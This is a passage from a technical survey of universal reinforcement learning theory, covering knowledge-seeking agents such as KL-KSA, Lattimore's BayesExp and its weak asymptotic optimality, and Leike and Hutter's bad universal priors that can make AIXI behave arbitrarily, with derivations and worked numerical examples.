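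Leike and Hutter found a related failure that occurs even without noisy observations. Universal priors commonly include programs that stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible observations can add up to less than 1. In their example with two environments, one action gives the observation 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, each with probability 0.1, and otherwise the environment ends. Another action gives 0 with probability 0.5 in both environments. Only the first action distinguishes the environments, yet the entropy formula gives it 0.432 bits and the useless action 0.5. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the useful action gets 1 bit and the useless one gets 0. Rescaling works here because the missing probability is the only defect, but it doesn't fix the problem of noisy observations such as fair coin flips.

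### KL-KSA

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaced surprise with information gain. Its agent, KL-KSA, works with any countable class of environments, including random ones, and any prior over them. The motive was still that AIXI does not fully explore its environment, according to the talk abstract in *Dagstuhl Seminar 13321 Reinforcement Learning* (Auer, Hutter and Orseau, 2013). Maximising information gain was an older idea, and *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) also credits Storck and colleagues, who published in 1995. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter added an analysis for the class of all computable random environments.

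The information-seeking value of a policy π after history h, up to some future step m, is

V_info(π, h) = Σ w(ν | h) × KL(ν, ξ),

where the sum runs over all candidate environments ν, w(ν | h) is the posterior weight of ν, and KL(ν, ξ) compares the probabilities that ν and ξ give to every possible sequence of observations up to step m if the agent follows π. KL-KSA follows the policy with the highest V_info.

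KL(ν, ξ) measures how much worse the agent's forecasts would be than those of someone who knew that ν was the true environment. V_info is the average of this prediction error over the agent's beliefs. The prediction error an agent expects equals the information it expects to gain, an identity that Aslanides and colleagues credit to Lattimore. V_info therefore also measures how much the agent expects its beliefs to change.

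For a single observation e, the derivation takes three lines. The expected information gain is

Σₑ ξ(e) Σᵥ w(ν | e) log₂ [w(ν | e) / w(ν)].

By Bayes' rule, w(ν | e) = w(ν) ν(e) / ξ(e). The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore ν(e)/ξ(e), and the product ξ(e) w(ν | e) in front of it is w(ν) ν(e). Substituting both gives

Σᵥ w(ν) Σₑ ν(e) log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)] = Σᵥ w(ν) KL(ν, ξ).

For action α, the agent's forecast is worse than an informed one by log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits if A is true and by about 0.208 bits if B is true. The average is 0.311 bits, the same as the information gain in the table.

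Some authors define the gain from an observation as the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. On average this equals the KL divergence, but for a single observation the two can differ, and the entropy drop can be negative. Suppose a surprising observation moves the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to ½ and ½. The agent is now less certain, so the entropy "gain" is −0.53 bits, while the KL divergence is +0.74 bits. Both definitions lead to the same plans, whether the agent adds up expected gains over a fixed period or discounts them, because the averages agree at every step.

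In the noise example, KL-KSA starts with α. If the outcome is 0, the agent knows that it is in B and has nothing more to learn. If it is 1, another try is worth 0.317 bits, slightly more than the first. After two 1s the next try is worth 0.269 bits, and after ten it is worth about 0.005. The value of α falls as the agent becomes convinced that it is in A, while β is worth exactly zero throughout.

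Orseau told Muehlhauser that he also expected the new agent to behave better than the old one in deterministic environments, by moving between sources of information instead of staying with one. But Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA have the same utility if all the hypotheses are deterministic, so any improvement would have to come from something else, such as the random hypotheses that KL-KSA also includes, a different horizon, or a comparison with the Square version.

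### A finite amount to learn

The main theorem about KL-KSA is that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI provably fails to do this in some environments, although it uses the same kind of mixture and updates it by the same rule.

The proof starts by bounding the total information the agent can expect to gain. On average, the information gained equals the uncertainty removed, and the agent cannot remove more uncertainty than it had at the start. Its expected gains over infinitely many steps therefore add up to at most the entropy of the prior, say 20 bits.

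Let K be the most information that any policy is expected to provide from the agent's current position, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. KL-KSA follows the policy that achieves K, so K counts information that the agent itself expects to gain. A gain of 1 bit at step 500 adds 1 bit to K at step 500, 0.9 bits at step 499, 0.81 bits at step 498, and so on, for a total of less than 10 bits. The expected sum of K over the agent's life is therefore at most 10 × 20 = 200 bits. Infinitely many non-negative numbers can have a finite sum only if they go to zero, so K goes to zero with probability 1.

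These expectations come from the agent's mixture ξ, but the conclusion also holds in the true environment μ. No event is more than 1/w(μ) times as likely under μ as under ξ, so an event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under μ.

AIXI has the same limit on its total information gain, but it does not follow the policy that achieves K, so the argument fails for AIXI at that step. Its own gains must go to zero, but there may still be plenty to learn from something it never tries.

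### From nothing left to learn to good predictions

If K is small, no policy can teach the agent much in the near future. By Lattimore's identity, this means that the expected prediction error is small for every policy, not just for the one the agent follows. As in Hutter's self-optimising theorem, the true environment's contribution cannot exceed the whole average, so

KL(μ, ξ) ≤ V_info(π, h) / w(μ | h)

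for every policy π. With probability 1, the posterior weight of μ does not go to zero, so as K vanishes, the agent's forecasts for any course of action approach the truth.

Suppose K has dropped to 0.0001 bits and μ has a posterior weight of 0.1. With a discount of 0.9, the last step of a 22-step horizon is discounted to about 0.109 of its full value. No policy can therefore have an expected gain of more than 0.0001/0.109 ≈ 0.0009 bits over the next 22 steps, and the true prediction error is at most ten times that, about 0.009 bits. Pinsker's inequality then implies that, under any policy, the agent's probability for any event within those 22 steps is within 0.06 of the true one.

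The budget also limits how often the agent can have much left to learn. If the sum of K is at most 200 bits, K can exceed 0.01 bits at no more than 20,000 steps on average, where the average is taken over the agent's own beliefs. If the true environment has a prior weight of 1/1000, the bound in that environment is a thousand times larger, or 20 million steps. The bound does not restrict when these steps occur.

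They can occur very late. Suppose two equally likely environments behave identically for a million steps and then diverge. The agent has 1 bit to gain, but with a discount of 0.9 that bit is worth almost nothing at the start. K stays near zero for almost a million steps, rises as the divergence approaches, and falls back to zero once the agent has seen which environment it is in. Until then, both weights stay at ½. KL-KSA can therefore "learn the environment" without identifying μ. Over a class as large as the computable environments, there can always be candidates that differ only beyond the horizon. The agent learns to predict the near-term consequences of the actions it could take, which is also what a reward-seeker with the same horizon would need to know.

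The predictions also start from the agent's current situation. KL-KSA learns the consequences of actions still open to it, not of those it could have taken in the past, such as choosing the other of two doors that lock behind it.

### Why the prior needs adjusting

The budget argument requires a prior with finite entropy, but the plain universal prior has infinite entropy. For each whole number n, there is an environment that displays n in binary and then does nothing. A program for it needs about log₂ n bits for the digits and 2 log₂ log₂ n bits to mark where they end, plus a constant. With weights of 2^(−K(ν)), this environment gets a weight of at least some constant times 1/(n (log₂ n)²). A weight of that size contributes about 1/(n log₂ n) bits to the entropy, up to a constant, and the sum of 1/(n log₂ n) over all n is infinite.

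The sum grows extremely slowly, so the slightly steeper prior that Cohen and colleagues use is enough to make the entropy finite. The entropy then involves the terms 2^(−K(ν)) × K(ν) × 2^(−εK(ν)). The product of the last two factors never exceeds a constant (about 5.3 for ε = 0.1), and the weights 2^(−K(ν)) add up to at most 1, so the total is finite. The steeper prior still gives every computable environment a positive weight.

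With infinite entropy, KL-KSA would be well defined only if it discounted future information or looked a limited number of steps ahead. Otherwise the available information could be infinite, and "the policy with the highest value" could be meaningless. Leike and Hutter let the agent look ahead only to a finite step m.

They also prove that, with a finite horizon, there are limit-computable policies within any chosen ε of the best knowledge-seeking value. A program can keep revising its output and will eventually settle on the right action, though nobody can tell when it has. For exactly optimal policies, they prove only a weaker bound, one level higher in the hierarchy of incomputable problems, where the program would also need an oracle for whether other programs ever halt.

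### Coins and traps

Orseau and colleagues say that KL-KSA does not consider noise to be information. If all candidates with positive weight give the same probabilities to the results of a course of action, then ξ gives those probabilities too, so every KL(ν, ξ) is zero and V_info is zero, however random the results are. This applies only to noise that the agent recognises as noise. A new agent facing a detuned television doesn't yet know that the picture has no pattern, so it can learn something by watching. But it can only watch for a limited time, because watching draws on the same finite budget as everything else.

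They also show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent whose goal was to predict correctly would have reason to enter a trap where all observations are the same whatever it does, because its predictions would be perfect from then on. Orseau raised this worry in his interview with Muehlhauser and replied that the knowledge-seeking agent gives no value to such actions, because it values only learning and can learn nothing in a trap.

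The agent avoids losing future information, so the protection depends on what it knows and what else there is to learn. For example, a building might have five rooms, each worth 1 bit and taking one step to inspect, and a door that is equally likely to be harmless or a trap that prevents any further learning. Trying the door is also worth 1 bit, because the agent finds out which it is. If the agent tries the door first, it expects 1 + ½ × 5 = 3.5 bits. If it inspects the rooms first, it expects 5 + 1 = 6 bits, so it leaves the door until last.

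But then KL-KSA opens the door, because learning 1 bit is better than learning none. Had it known from the start that the door was a trap, it would have had nothing to learn by opening it, so it would have stayed away until it had explored every room and then been indifferent. KL-KSA avoids known traps while it has something left to learn elsewhere, and postpones suspected ones. Researchers later took up the separate question of whether an agent that has to be asymptotically optimal for reward can be even this cautious.

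Whether a place is a trap in this sense does not depend on its reward. A room with nothing new to see would be as much of a trap to KL-KSA if it gave a reward of 1 forever as if it gave 0, while a place with low reward but many novelties would not be a trap.

### Exploring without a price

In the interview, Orseau described the agent's goal as one for which "exploration is exploitation". AIXI stops exploring because it compares a small chance of a better reward with the reward it is already getting. KL-KSA has no separate reward that it could lose by exploring.

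Orseau's counterexample to AIXI shows the difference. If the environment in which leaving now gives a reward of 1 forever has a weight of 0.001, AIXI stays, because that weight is far too small to make it give up the ½ it gets by staying. A knowledge-seeking agent that already knows what staying does expects 0 bits of information from staying and about 0.011 bits from leaving, so it leaves. It would leave even if the weight were one millionth, because leaving would still give it some information and staying would give it none.

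The agent also has to keep leaving forever. If it stopped after some step T, it would see the same history in the original environment, where leaving never gives reward, as in one where leaving gives reward 1 after T. It would therefore make the same forecast about leaving in both. But by the theorem on untaken actions, its forecast has to approach 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. The same forecast can't do both, so the agent never stops leaving, even though the total it can expect to learn is finite. Each excursion rules out more candidates, and the weight of those that remain keeps shrinking without reaching zero.

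In the original environment, late excursions yield almost no reward, so this persistence brings the agent's shortfall in reward arbitrarily close to ½ again and again. The agent is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal in the usual sense. It keeps leaving even once it can predict that staying would yield more reward.

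## 2013: BayesExp, a reward-seeking agent with phases of knowledge-seeking

KL-KSA learns what would follow from any course of action but never uses this knowledge to earn reward, whereas AIXI uses everything it knows to earn reward but can stop learning too early. An obvious way to combine them is to explore like KL-KSA for a while and then switch permanently to the Bayes-optimal policy.

### Why the agent cannot explore first and exploit later

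Leike works through this plan in his thesis. While the agent explores, its value estimates approach the true values for all policies at once, so the policy it estimates to be best gets closer to optimal. For any true environment μ and any tolerance, exploring for long enough would therefore make it safe to switch. But the agent cannot tell when it has explored long enough, because it would have to know μ to check whether its policy is close enough to the best one for μ.

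Fixing the date of the switch in advance does not help, because the agent is an ordinary Bayes-optimal agent after the switch, and Orseau's counterexample to AIXI still works if it begins on that date. The agent also cannot stop exploring permanently once it expects to learn little, because two environments may behave identically for the first million steps and then differ.

So the agent has to keep checking whether there is something to learn, using only its own beliefs. It can do this with the information-seeking value V_info, because V_info is an average over those beliefs and doesn't involve μ.

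### The algorithm

BayesExp is the agent that Lattimore proposed in *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, his 2013 doctoral thesis. It uses a sequence of thresholds ε₁, ε₂, ε₃, …, which are positive and fall towards zero. Write Hₜ(εₜ) for the effective horizon at step t when the chosen fraction ε is εₜ. BayesExp repeats the following forever:

1. Calculate the most information, in bits, that any policy is expected to provide over the next Hₜ(εₜ) steps.
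2. If this is more than εₜ, follow the knowledge-seeking policy for all Hₜ(εₜ) steps.
3. Otherwise, follow the Bayes-optimal policy for one step.

The threshold has to fall because no fixed threshold is low enough for every environment. Suppose the agent ignored anything below 0.01 bits. If the true environment had a posterior weight of 1/1000, an average prediction error of 0.01 bits would allow an error of 10 bits in the true environment, which could mean almost any mistake. The agent doesn't know this weight, so it can't pick a low enough threshold in advance and has to keep lowering it.

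An exploration phase lasts a whole horizon for the same reason that the agent in Leike's corridor example has to walk to the end. Committing to the full phase also ensures that the agent collects the information it expected when it set out. The agent exploits one step at a time so that it can start exploring as soon as something worth learning comes within its horizon.

BayesExp uses the same number, εₜ, as both an amount of information and a share of future reward. As εₜ falls, the agent will explore for smaller amounts of information and looks further ahead for them.

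BayesExp decides whether to explore by comparing the total information available with the threshold. It ignores whether the information would help it earn reward, so it explores a box of stones of unknown colours even if the colours affect nothing else. It also ignores whether it would get the same information by exploiting.

### A run by hand

Suppose staying put gives a reward of 0.8 at every step. Pressing a button instead gives 0 before some step k and 1 from step k onwards. The agent assigns weight ½ to the button never working, ¼ to k = 1, ⅛ to k = 2, 1/16 to k = 3, and so on. The entropy of this prior is 2 bits. The discount factor is ½, so the horizon is one step for ε = ½, two steps for ε = ¼ and three for ε = ⅛.

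A Bayes-optimal agent never presses the button. In the case where the button never works, a press reduces the value from 0.8 to at most 0.4. Even if pressing gave a reward of 1 forever in every other case, its average value would be at most ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 1 = 0.7, which is still less than 0.8. Staying teaches the agent nothing, so it makes the same calculation at every step. If the button starts working, the agent misses out on a reward of 0.2 per step forever.

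Let BayesExp use ε = ½ for steps 1 to 3, ¼ for steps 4 to 15 and ⅛ for steps 16 to 63, halving the threshold each time the step number quadruples. If the button in fact never works, the run goes as follows:

| Step | Threshold | Horizon | Most it can expect to learn | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 1 | 0.811 bits | presses |
| 2 | ½ | 1 | 0.650 bits | presses |
| 3 | ½ | 1 | 0.469 bits | stays |
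| 4 | ¼ | 2 | 0.773 bits | presses at steps 4 and 5 |
| 6 | ¼ | 2 | 0.177 bits | stays |
| 7 to 15 | ¼ | 2 | 0.19 to 0.20 bits | stays |
| 16 | ⅛ | 3 | 0.196 bits | presses at steps 16, 17 and 18 |

At step 1, the button works with probability ¼, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The failed press rules out k = 1, which lowers the probability to ⅙ at step 2. At step 3 it is 1/10, too low to pass the threshold.

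The available information rises again at step 4, partly because the agent now looks two steps ahead and partly because it skipped a press. If the button works at step 4, k could be 3 or 4. The available information then stays below ¼ until step 15. The agent explores again at step 16 because the threshold has fallen, although there is hardly more to learn than before.

After step 18, the agent gives the button only about a 1 in 262,000 chance of ever working, and it can learn less than 0.0001 bits by pressing it. The threshold first falls below what the agent can learn at step 67,108,864, when the threshold is 1/16,384. The agent then presses the button 14 times in a row.

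If the button had started working at step 5, BayesExp would have found out immediately, had nothing left to learn, and pressed it forever. If it had started working at step 20, BayesExp would have lost 0.2 per step for 67 million steps before finding out. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior would never have found out.

### The theorem

Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class of environments, including stochastic ones. As Leike states it, the theorem requires that the effective horizon for a fixed ε not shrink over time and that Hₜ(εₜ)/εₜ grow more slowly than t.

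The second condition limits how fast the thresholds may fall. With a discount factor of 0.9 and εₜ = 1/√t, the threshold at step one million is 0.001 and the horizon is 66 steps. The horizon divided by the threshold is 66,000, or 6.6% of t. At step 10¹² this ratio is about 0.013% of t, so these thresholds fall slowly enough. With εₜ = 1/t, the ratio would grow faster than t, so the thresholds would fall too fast.

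A suitable sequence exists whenever the horizon for every fixed ε grows more slowly than time. Under the discount 1/t², the horizon is about t/ε, and no sequence works. Lattimore's theorem on fast-growing horizons shows that no deterministic policy can be weakly optimal in such a case, so the limitation is not specific to BayesExp. Leike and Hutter combine the two results and describe slow horizon growth as necessary and sufficient for weak optimality.

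The theorem also covers the random environments that Lattimore and Hutter had left out in 2011. Unlike their coin-flipping agent, BayesExp explores only when it expects to learn something. The proof can therefore rely on there being only a finite amount to learn, rather than on the agent eventually taking a lucky series of actions.

### How much time goes on exploring

Over its lifetime, the agent can expect to gain at most Ent(w) bits of information, where Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior. Each exploration phase that starts at step s has an expected information gain of more than εₛ bits. The agent may also learn while it exploits, but that only leaves less information to gain by exploring.

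Let S be the sum of the thresholds at the starts of all the phases in the agent's life. The budget implies that the expected value of S is at most Ent(w), which is 2 bits in the button example.

Now take any step t. The thresholds never rise, so every phase that began by step t contributed at least εₜ to S, and there can have been at most S/εₜ such phases. None of them lasted longer than Hₜ(εₜ) steps, because horizons do not shrink over time and a lower threshold only lengthens them. Therefore

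steps spent exploring by time t ≤ S × Hₜ(εₜ)/εₜ.

The expected value of S so far comes from the agent's mixture ξ. In the true environment μ, it can be at most 1/w(μ) times as large, where w(μ) is the prior weight of μ. This gives

expected steps spent exploring by time t ≤ Ent(w) × Hₜ(εₜ) / (w(μ) × εₜ).

Only Hₜ(εₜ)/εₜ depends on t. The theorem requires it to grow more slowly than t so that the expected share of time spent exploring goes to zero.

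Weak optimality requires this with probability 1, not just on average. S is never negative and has a finite expected value, so with probability 1 it is a fixed finite number and S × Hₜ(εₜ)/εₜ also grows more slowly than t.

The bound does not guarantee that exploration ever ends. In the button example, exploration continues forever because the agent always has a little left to learn and the threshold eventually falls below any positive amount.

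### Why the rest of the time is nearly optimal

When BayesExp exploits, every policy's expected information gain within the horizon is at most εₜ bits. As in the argument for KL-KSA, this limits the agent's prediction error in the true environment μ to εₜ/w(μ | h) for every policy, including the best one for μ. By Pinsker's inequality, this also bounds the error in any predicted probability. Rewards beyond the horizon can change a value by at most εₜ.

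The agent's estimates for the Bayes-optimal policy and for the best policy are therefore both nearly right. Since the Bayes-optimal policy has the higher estimate, it can't be much worse in reality. Adding up the errors gives

shortfall of the Bayes-optimal policy ≤ 2εₜ + 1.18 × √(εₜ / w(μ | h)).

For a threshold of 0.0001 and a posterior weight of 0.1, the shortfall is less than 0.04. With probability 1, the posterior weight of μ does not go to zero, so the shortfall goes to zero as the threshold falls.

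The bound applies to an agent that follows the Bayes-optimal policy from the current step onward, but BayesExp may start exploring a few steps later. In the button example, the agent stays put at step 15 and receives 0.8, then presses a dead button at steps 16 to 18 and receives nothing. Those later presses lower the value of its policy at step 15 from 0.8 to 0.45, even though it acts well at that step.

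If the agent's course is predictable, each exploration phase mainly worsens the steps within one horizon before it, which at most about doubles the number of bad steps. In a random environment, there may be only a chance that a phase will start soon, and the extra shortfall is then roughly limited by the probability that one starts within the horizon. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, face the same difficulty with a version of BayesExp for finite classes of environments. They show that this probability cannot be high very often without leading to actual exploration phases, whose number is limited.

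Weak optimality follows from splitting the average shortfall between two groups of steps. Exploration steps and the steps just before them may have a shortfall of up to 1, but they take up a vanishing share of the time. At the remaining steps, the shortfall goes to zero.

### What the prior can and cannot do

The prior affects these bounds through its entropy and the weight it gives the true environment. A poor prior can make Ent(w)/w(μ) very large, but this ratio does not grow with time, so it cannot change the limit. The budget argument requires only that the prior have finite entropy, which the slightly steeper universal prior ensures, and give the true environment positive weight.

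BayesExp ignores predicted rewards when it decides whether to explore. A misleading prior can delay the press by making the alternative so improbable that exploring seems to offer little information, but the threshold for exploring eventually falls low enough that BayesExp presses. AIXI has no such protection, because its prior also determines whether it explores.

### Why BayesExp is not strongly optimal

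BayesExp makes no random choices once a rule for breaking ties is fixed, so by Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 theorem it cannot be strongly optimal over the computable environments. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, still lists it as a weakly optimal agent and cites the same obstacle for deterministic agents.

In the button example, BayesExp presses the button infinitely often even if it never works. At the start of the exploration phase at step 16, BayesExp's value is 0.1 and the best possible value is 0.8, a gap of 0.7. At step 67,108,864, the phase lasts 14 steps and the gap is almost the full 0.8. Exploration becomes rarer, but each phase lasts a whole horizon and the horizon keeps growing, so each phase loses more reward and the gap never settles at zero.

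Nothing in this example is random, so the expected gap equals the actual gap, and BayesExp is not optimal in mean either. To be optimal in mean, it would have to randomise so that exploration is improbable at each step, not just rare over time.

### Computability

Lattimore's thesis studies how much data an agent needs and sets aside how much computation it needs. It even includes agents that provably no program can compute. BayesExp is one of them, at least for the class of all computable environments, because no computable policy is weakly optimal in that class.

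The next best thing would be a limit-computable agent, whose actions a program would eventually get right. Leike and Hutter regard this as the minimum for an ideal model to be useful, since an ordinary computer could not otherwise approximate it. They place BayesExp one level higher in the hierarchy of incomputable problems and expect that it isn't limit computable, but they leave the question open. The difficulty is that the algorithm uses exactly optimal policies for both reward and information.

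Leike and Hutter therefore replace these with nearly optimal policies. At step t, their agent either exploits with a policy whose value in the mixture is within 2⁻ᵗ of the best, or explores with one whose expected information gain is within εₜ/2 bits of the maximum. If the thresholds εₜ are computable and satisfy the same growth condition as before, the agent is limit computable.

The proof of weak optimality needs almost no changes. The error of 2⁻ᵗ goes to zero, so exploitation is still nearly optimal in the limit. An exploration phase starts only if more than εₜ bits are available, so the approximate policy is still expected to provide more than εₜ/2 bits. The agent may need twice as many phases to gain the same total information, which doubles the bound on exploration steps but does not change how fast it grows.

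## 2015: Bad universal priors and the optimality notions they defeat

AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, and unlike BayesExp, AIXI has no protection against a bad prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found that a bad enough choice of machine can make AIXI imitate any computable policy, however poor.

### Why prediction survives a change of machine

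In the theory of prediction, the choice of machine matters much less. The invariance theorem states that, for any two suitable universal machines, the shortest programs for the same string differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with LISP and Python. A Python program can start with a LISP interpreter and then run any LISP program, so the interpreter's length limits the difference.

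The same constant limits how much the choice of machine can increase the errors of a predictor that uses a universal prior. If a sequence contains no randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints it, so changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every choice.

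The constant can be enormous. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) gives the example of a string of a million coin flips, which an ordinary machine gives a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). Müller's bad machine prints the string if its input is 0, and if the input starts with 1, it runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The bad machine is still universal, but it gives the string a probability of more than ½. For predictors that only approximate the universal mixture, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that the guarantee keeps its form under a new machine, but the approximation error can grow by a factor of about 4ᶜ if program lengths differ by up to c bits, so a difference of ten bits would allow a factor of about a million.

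Even so, a predictor with a bad machine recovers. It receives the next symbol whatever it predicted, so if it expects Müller's string and the actual sequence is different, it soon sees a wrong symbol and drops the hypothesis. An agent, however, sees only the results of its own actions, so if its prior makes it avoid an action, it may never get the data that would correct the prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

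### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's simplest bad prior is for an agent with a finite lifetime, which cares only about the rewards in its first m steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and let U be an ordinary universal machine. Leike and Hutter build another machine, U′, whose programs all start with m extra bits. U′ runs the rest of the program on U, but swaps the two actions at step k if the k-th extra bit is 1.

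Every environment now comes in 2ᵐ equally weighted versions, one for each pattern of swaps. For example, if one version gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0 at the first step, another does the opposite, so on average both actions give a reward of ½. The first reward may reveal whether U′ swapped the actions at step 1, but not whether it swapped them at step 2, because the extra bits are independent.

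Nothing the agent does during its lifetime changes its expected reward, so every policy is Bayes-optimal. AIXI's actions therefore depend only on its rule for breaking ties.

Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is unnatural. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, it has no program of 1,000 bits or fewer. It also works only for that lifetime, since the actions have their usual effects from step 1,001 onwards.

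### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior needs no finite lifetime and can make AIXI follow any computable policy π that it expects to earn more than some small amount ε. The construction uses an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ while the agent obeys π. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

ξ′ = (1 − ε) × ν + ε × ξ.

These are the weights in Leike's thesis. The 2015 paper uses ½ and ε/2, which works equally well. The proof has five steps:

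1. ξ′ is still a universal mixture. Every environment keeps at least ε times its old weight, and ν is a legitimate candidate because a program can check whether the agent has deviated from a computable policy.
2. Obedience never changes the weights of ν and ξ. Along π, both give the same probability to every observation, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at 1 − ε and ε.
3. Obeying π is worth V(π, ξ, h), because ν and ξ also agree about all the rewards that obedience will bring.
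4. Deviating is worth at most ε. In ν it is worth 0, and ξ has weight ε and can promise a value of at most 1.
5. Whenever V(π, ξ, h) is greater than ε, the next action of π is therefore the only optimal one.

The first step requires ξ itself to be a candidate environment. Leike and Hutter use a class that contains ξ and is slightly larger than the class of computable environments. For classes that do not contain ξ, Leike's thesis pairs every environment with a copy that leads to hell after a deviation.

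Suppose ε is 0.001 and π earns 0.3 per step. Even if ξ alone predicted a reward of 1 forever after a deviation, deviating would be worth only 0.001, so AIXI keeps earning 0.3. AIXI calculates correctly, but it considers hell very likely, and nothing it sees while following π can count against that belief.

Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic because the fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology. AIXI can stop following π only if π yields low enough reward. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's estimate of π's value approaches the true value, so if π earns no reward, the estimate eventually falls below ε and the proof no longer applies.

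Under Orseau's good enough effect, AIXI can explore for a while before it settles, but a dogmatic prior can stop it from exploring at all. With such a prior, AIXI can get stuck on any lever with a non-zero expected reward in a bandit problem. In a sequence prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, it can get stuck on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing.

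The prior can also make AIXI follow a policy π until the remaining rewards are negligible. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after step 44 contributes less than 1% of the total value at the start. There are only finitely many possible histories of up to 44 steps, so ε can be set below the value of π after every one of them. AIXI then copies π for all 44 steps, and its initial value is within 0.01 of π's in every environment, even an incomputable one.

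### The Gödel prior

Leike's thesis adds a bad machine for AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation of AIXI. AIXItl considers programs up to length l and runs each for at most t steps per action. Each program outputs an action and a number meant as a lower bound on the value of its policy. AIXItl searches for proofs, up to some length n, that a program's number is never too high. Among the programs with such a proof, it follows the one with the highest number.

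The proofs have to use some formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Let q be a program that lists all the consequences of these axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. Leike's machine U′ chooses the k-th action by first running q for k steps. If q has halted, U′ outputs 2, and otherwise it does the same as U.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, q never halts, so U and U′ always produce the same output. But if q did halt, 2 would be too high for any policy, since values never exceed 1. A proof that some program's number is never too high would therefore prove that q never halts, and so that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So AIXItl finds no acceptable program, however large t, l and n are, and never acts.

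AIXI would behave the same on both machines because they define the same mixture. The failure comes from AIXItl's reliance on proofs. Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated and points out that a program can approximate nearly optimal versions of AIXI in the limit without using AIXItl.

### Intelligence that depends on the machine

The dogmatic prior also undermines a well-known measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter informally defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal score for a policy π is

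Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the value of π in environment ν at the start, and the sum runs over all environments. This is simply the value of π in the mixture ξ. AIXI has the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure, because AIXI is defined to maximise this value. Hutter's "balanced Pareto optimality" is the same property under another name.

With a different prior, AIXI can score almost as badly as possible. An agent that minimises expected reward gets the lowest score. A computable policy can come arbitrarily close to this score by storing that agent's actions for the first steps in a table, because discounting gives later steps little weight. With a dogmatic prior for this policy, AIXI acts almost the same way, so its score under the original measure is close to the minimum.

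Changing the measure instead of the agent can also make AIXI score close to 0. Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. A measure could give a weight of 0.999 to an environment where going left first gives a reward of 0 forever and any other first action gives a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

Any computable policy, even one that always does nothing, can also score close to the maximum. Under a dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI has the highest score and behaves almost exactly like the policy, so the policy scores almost as high.

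*From AGI to ASI* accurately describes AIXI's optimality as relative to the universal prior: no other agent has a higher expected reward under that prior. It also calls the prior mathematically motivated and not arbitrary. But the mathematics motivates a family of universal priors, and Leike and Hutter show that the choice among them can almost completely change which agents count as intelligent. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. In his thesis, Leike says this seriously challenges Hutter's expectation that AIXI would be "universally optimal".

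### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality doesn't depend on a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has it.

Suppose a policy σ did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. Then the two policies must choose different actions after some history h that both can reach. Consider an environment that produces the observations and rewards of h whatever the agent does. After h, the agent gets a reward of 1 forever if it takes π's next action, and 0 forever otherwise. π does better than σ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

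Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" of π. It is computable even if π is not, because its program needs only the finite history h and one action. The environment also needs only finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is just as trivial in many smaller classes of environments.

### What is left

Leike and Hutter compare the notions of optimality that researchers had proposed by then:

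| Notion | Problem or result in the class of all computable environments |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy for the true environment | The agent would have to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | Every policy has it |
| Balanced Pareto optimality (maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence) | Depends on the universal machine |
| Self-optimising policies | None exist for this class |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | Impossible, by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem of 2011 |
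| Weak asymptotic optimality | BayesExp has it, AIXI does not |

The entry for strong optimality is too pessimistic because the theorem covers only deterministic policies. Leike corrects this in his thesis, where the optimality notion not ruled out is asymptotic optimality in general.

Weak optimality is objective because its definition doesn't involve a prior. It is also non-trivial, since BayesExp satisfies it and AIXI doesn't. Leike and Hutter present it as the only achievable notion on their list that is both objective and non-trivial, although they doubt that it is a good criterion.

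### Are the bad machines just unnatural?

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines should count as unnatural, but a theorem about natural machines would need a definition of "natural". One candidate is that a natural machine and an ordinary machine U can imitate each other with short compilers. A compiler here is the extra code that lets one machine run another's programs. For the bad machines, Leike and Hutter give upper limits on the lengths of these compilers, and Leike's thesis adds the Gödel prior:

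| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on U | Extra bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + a constant | 0 |

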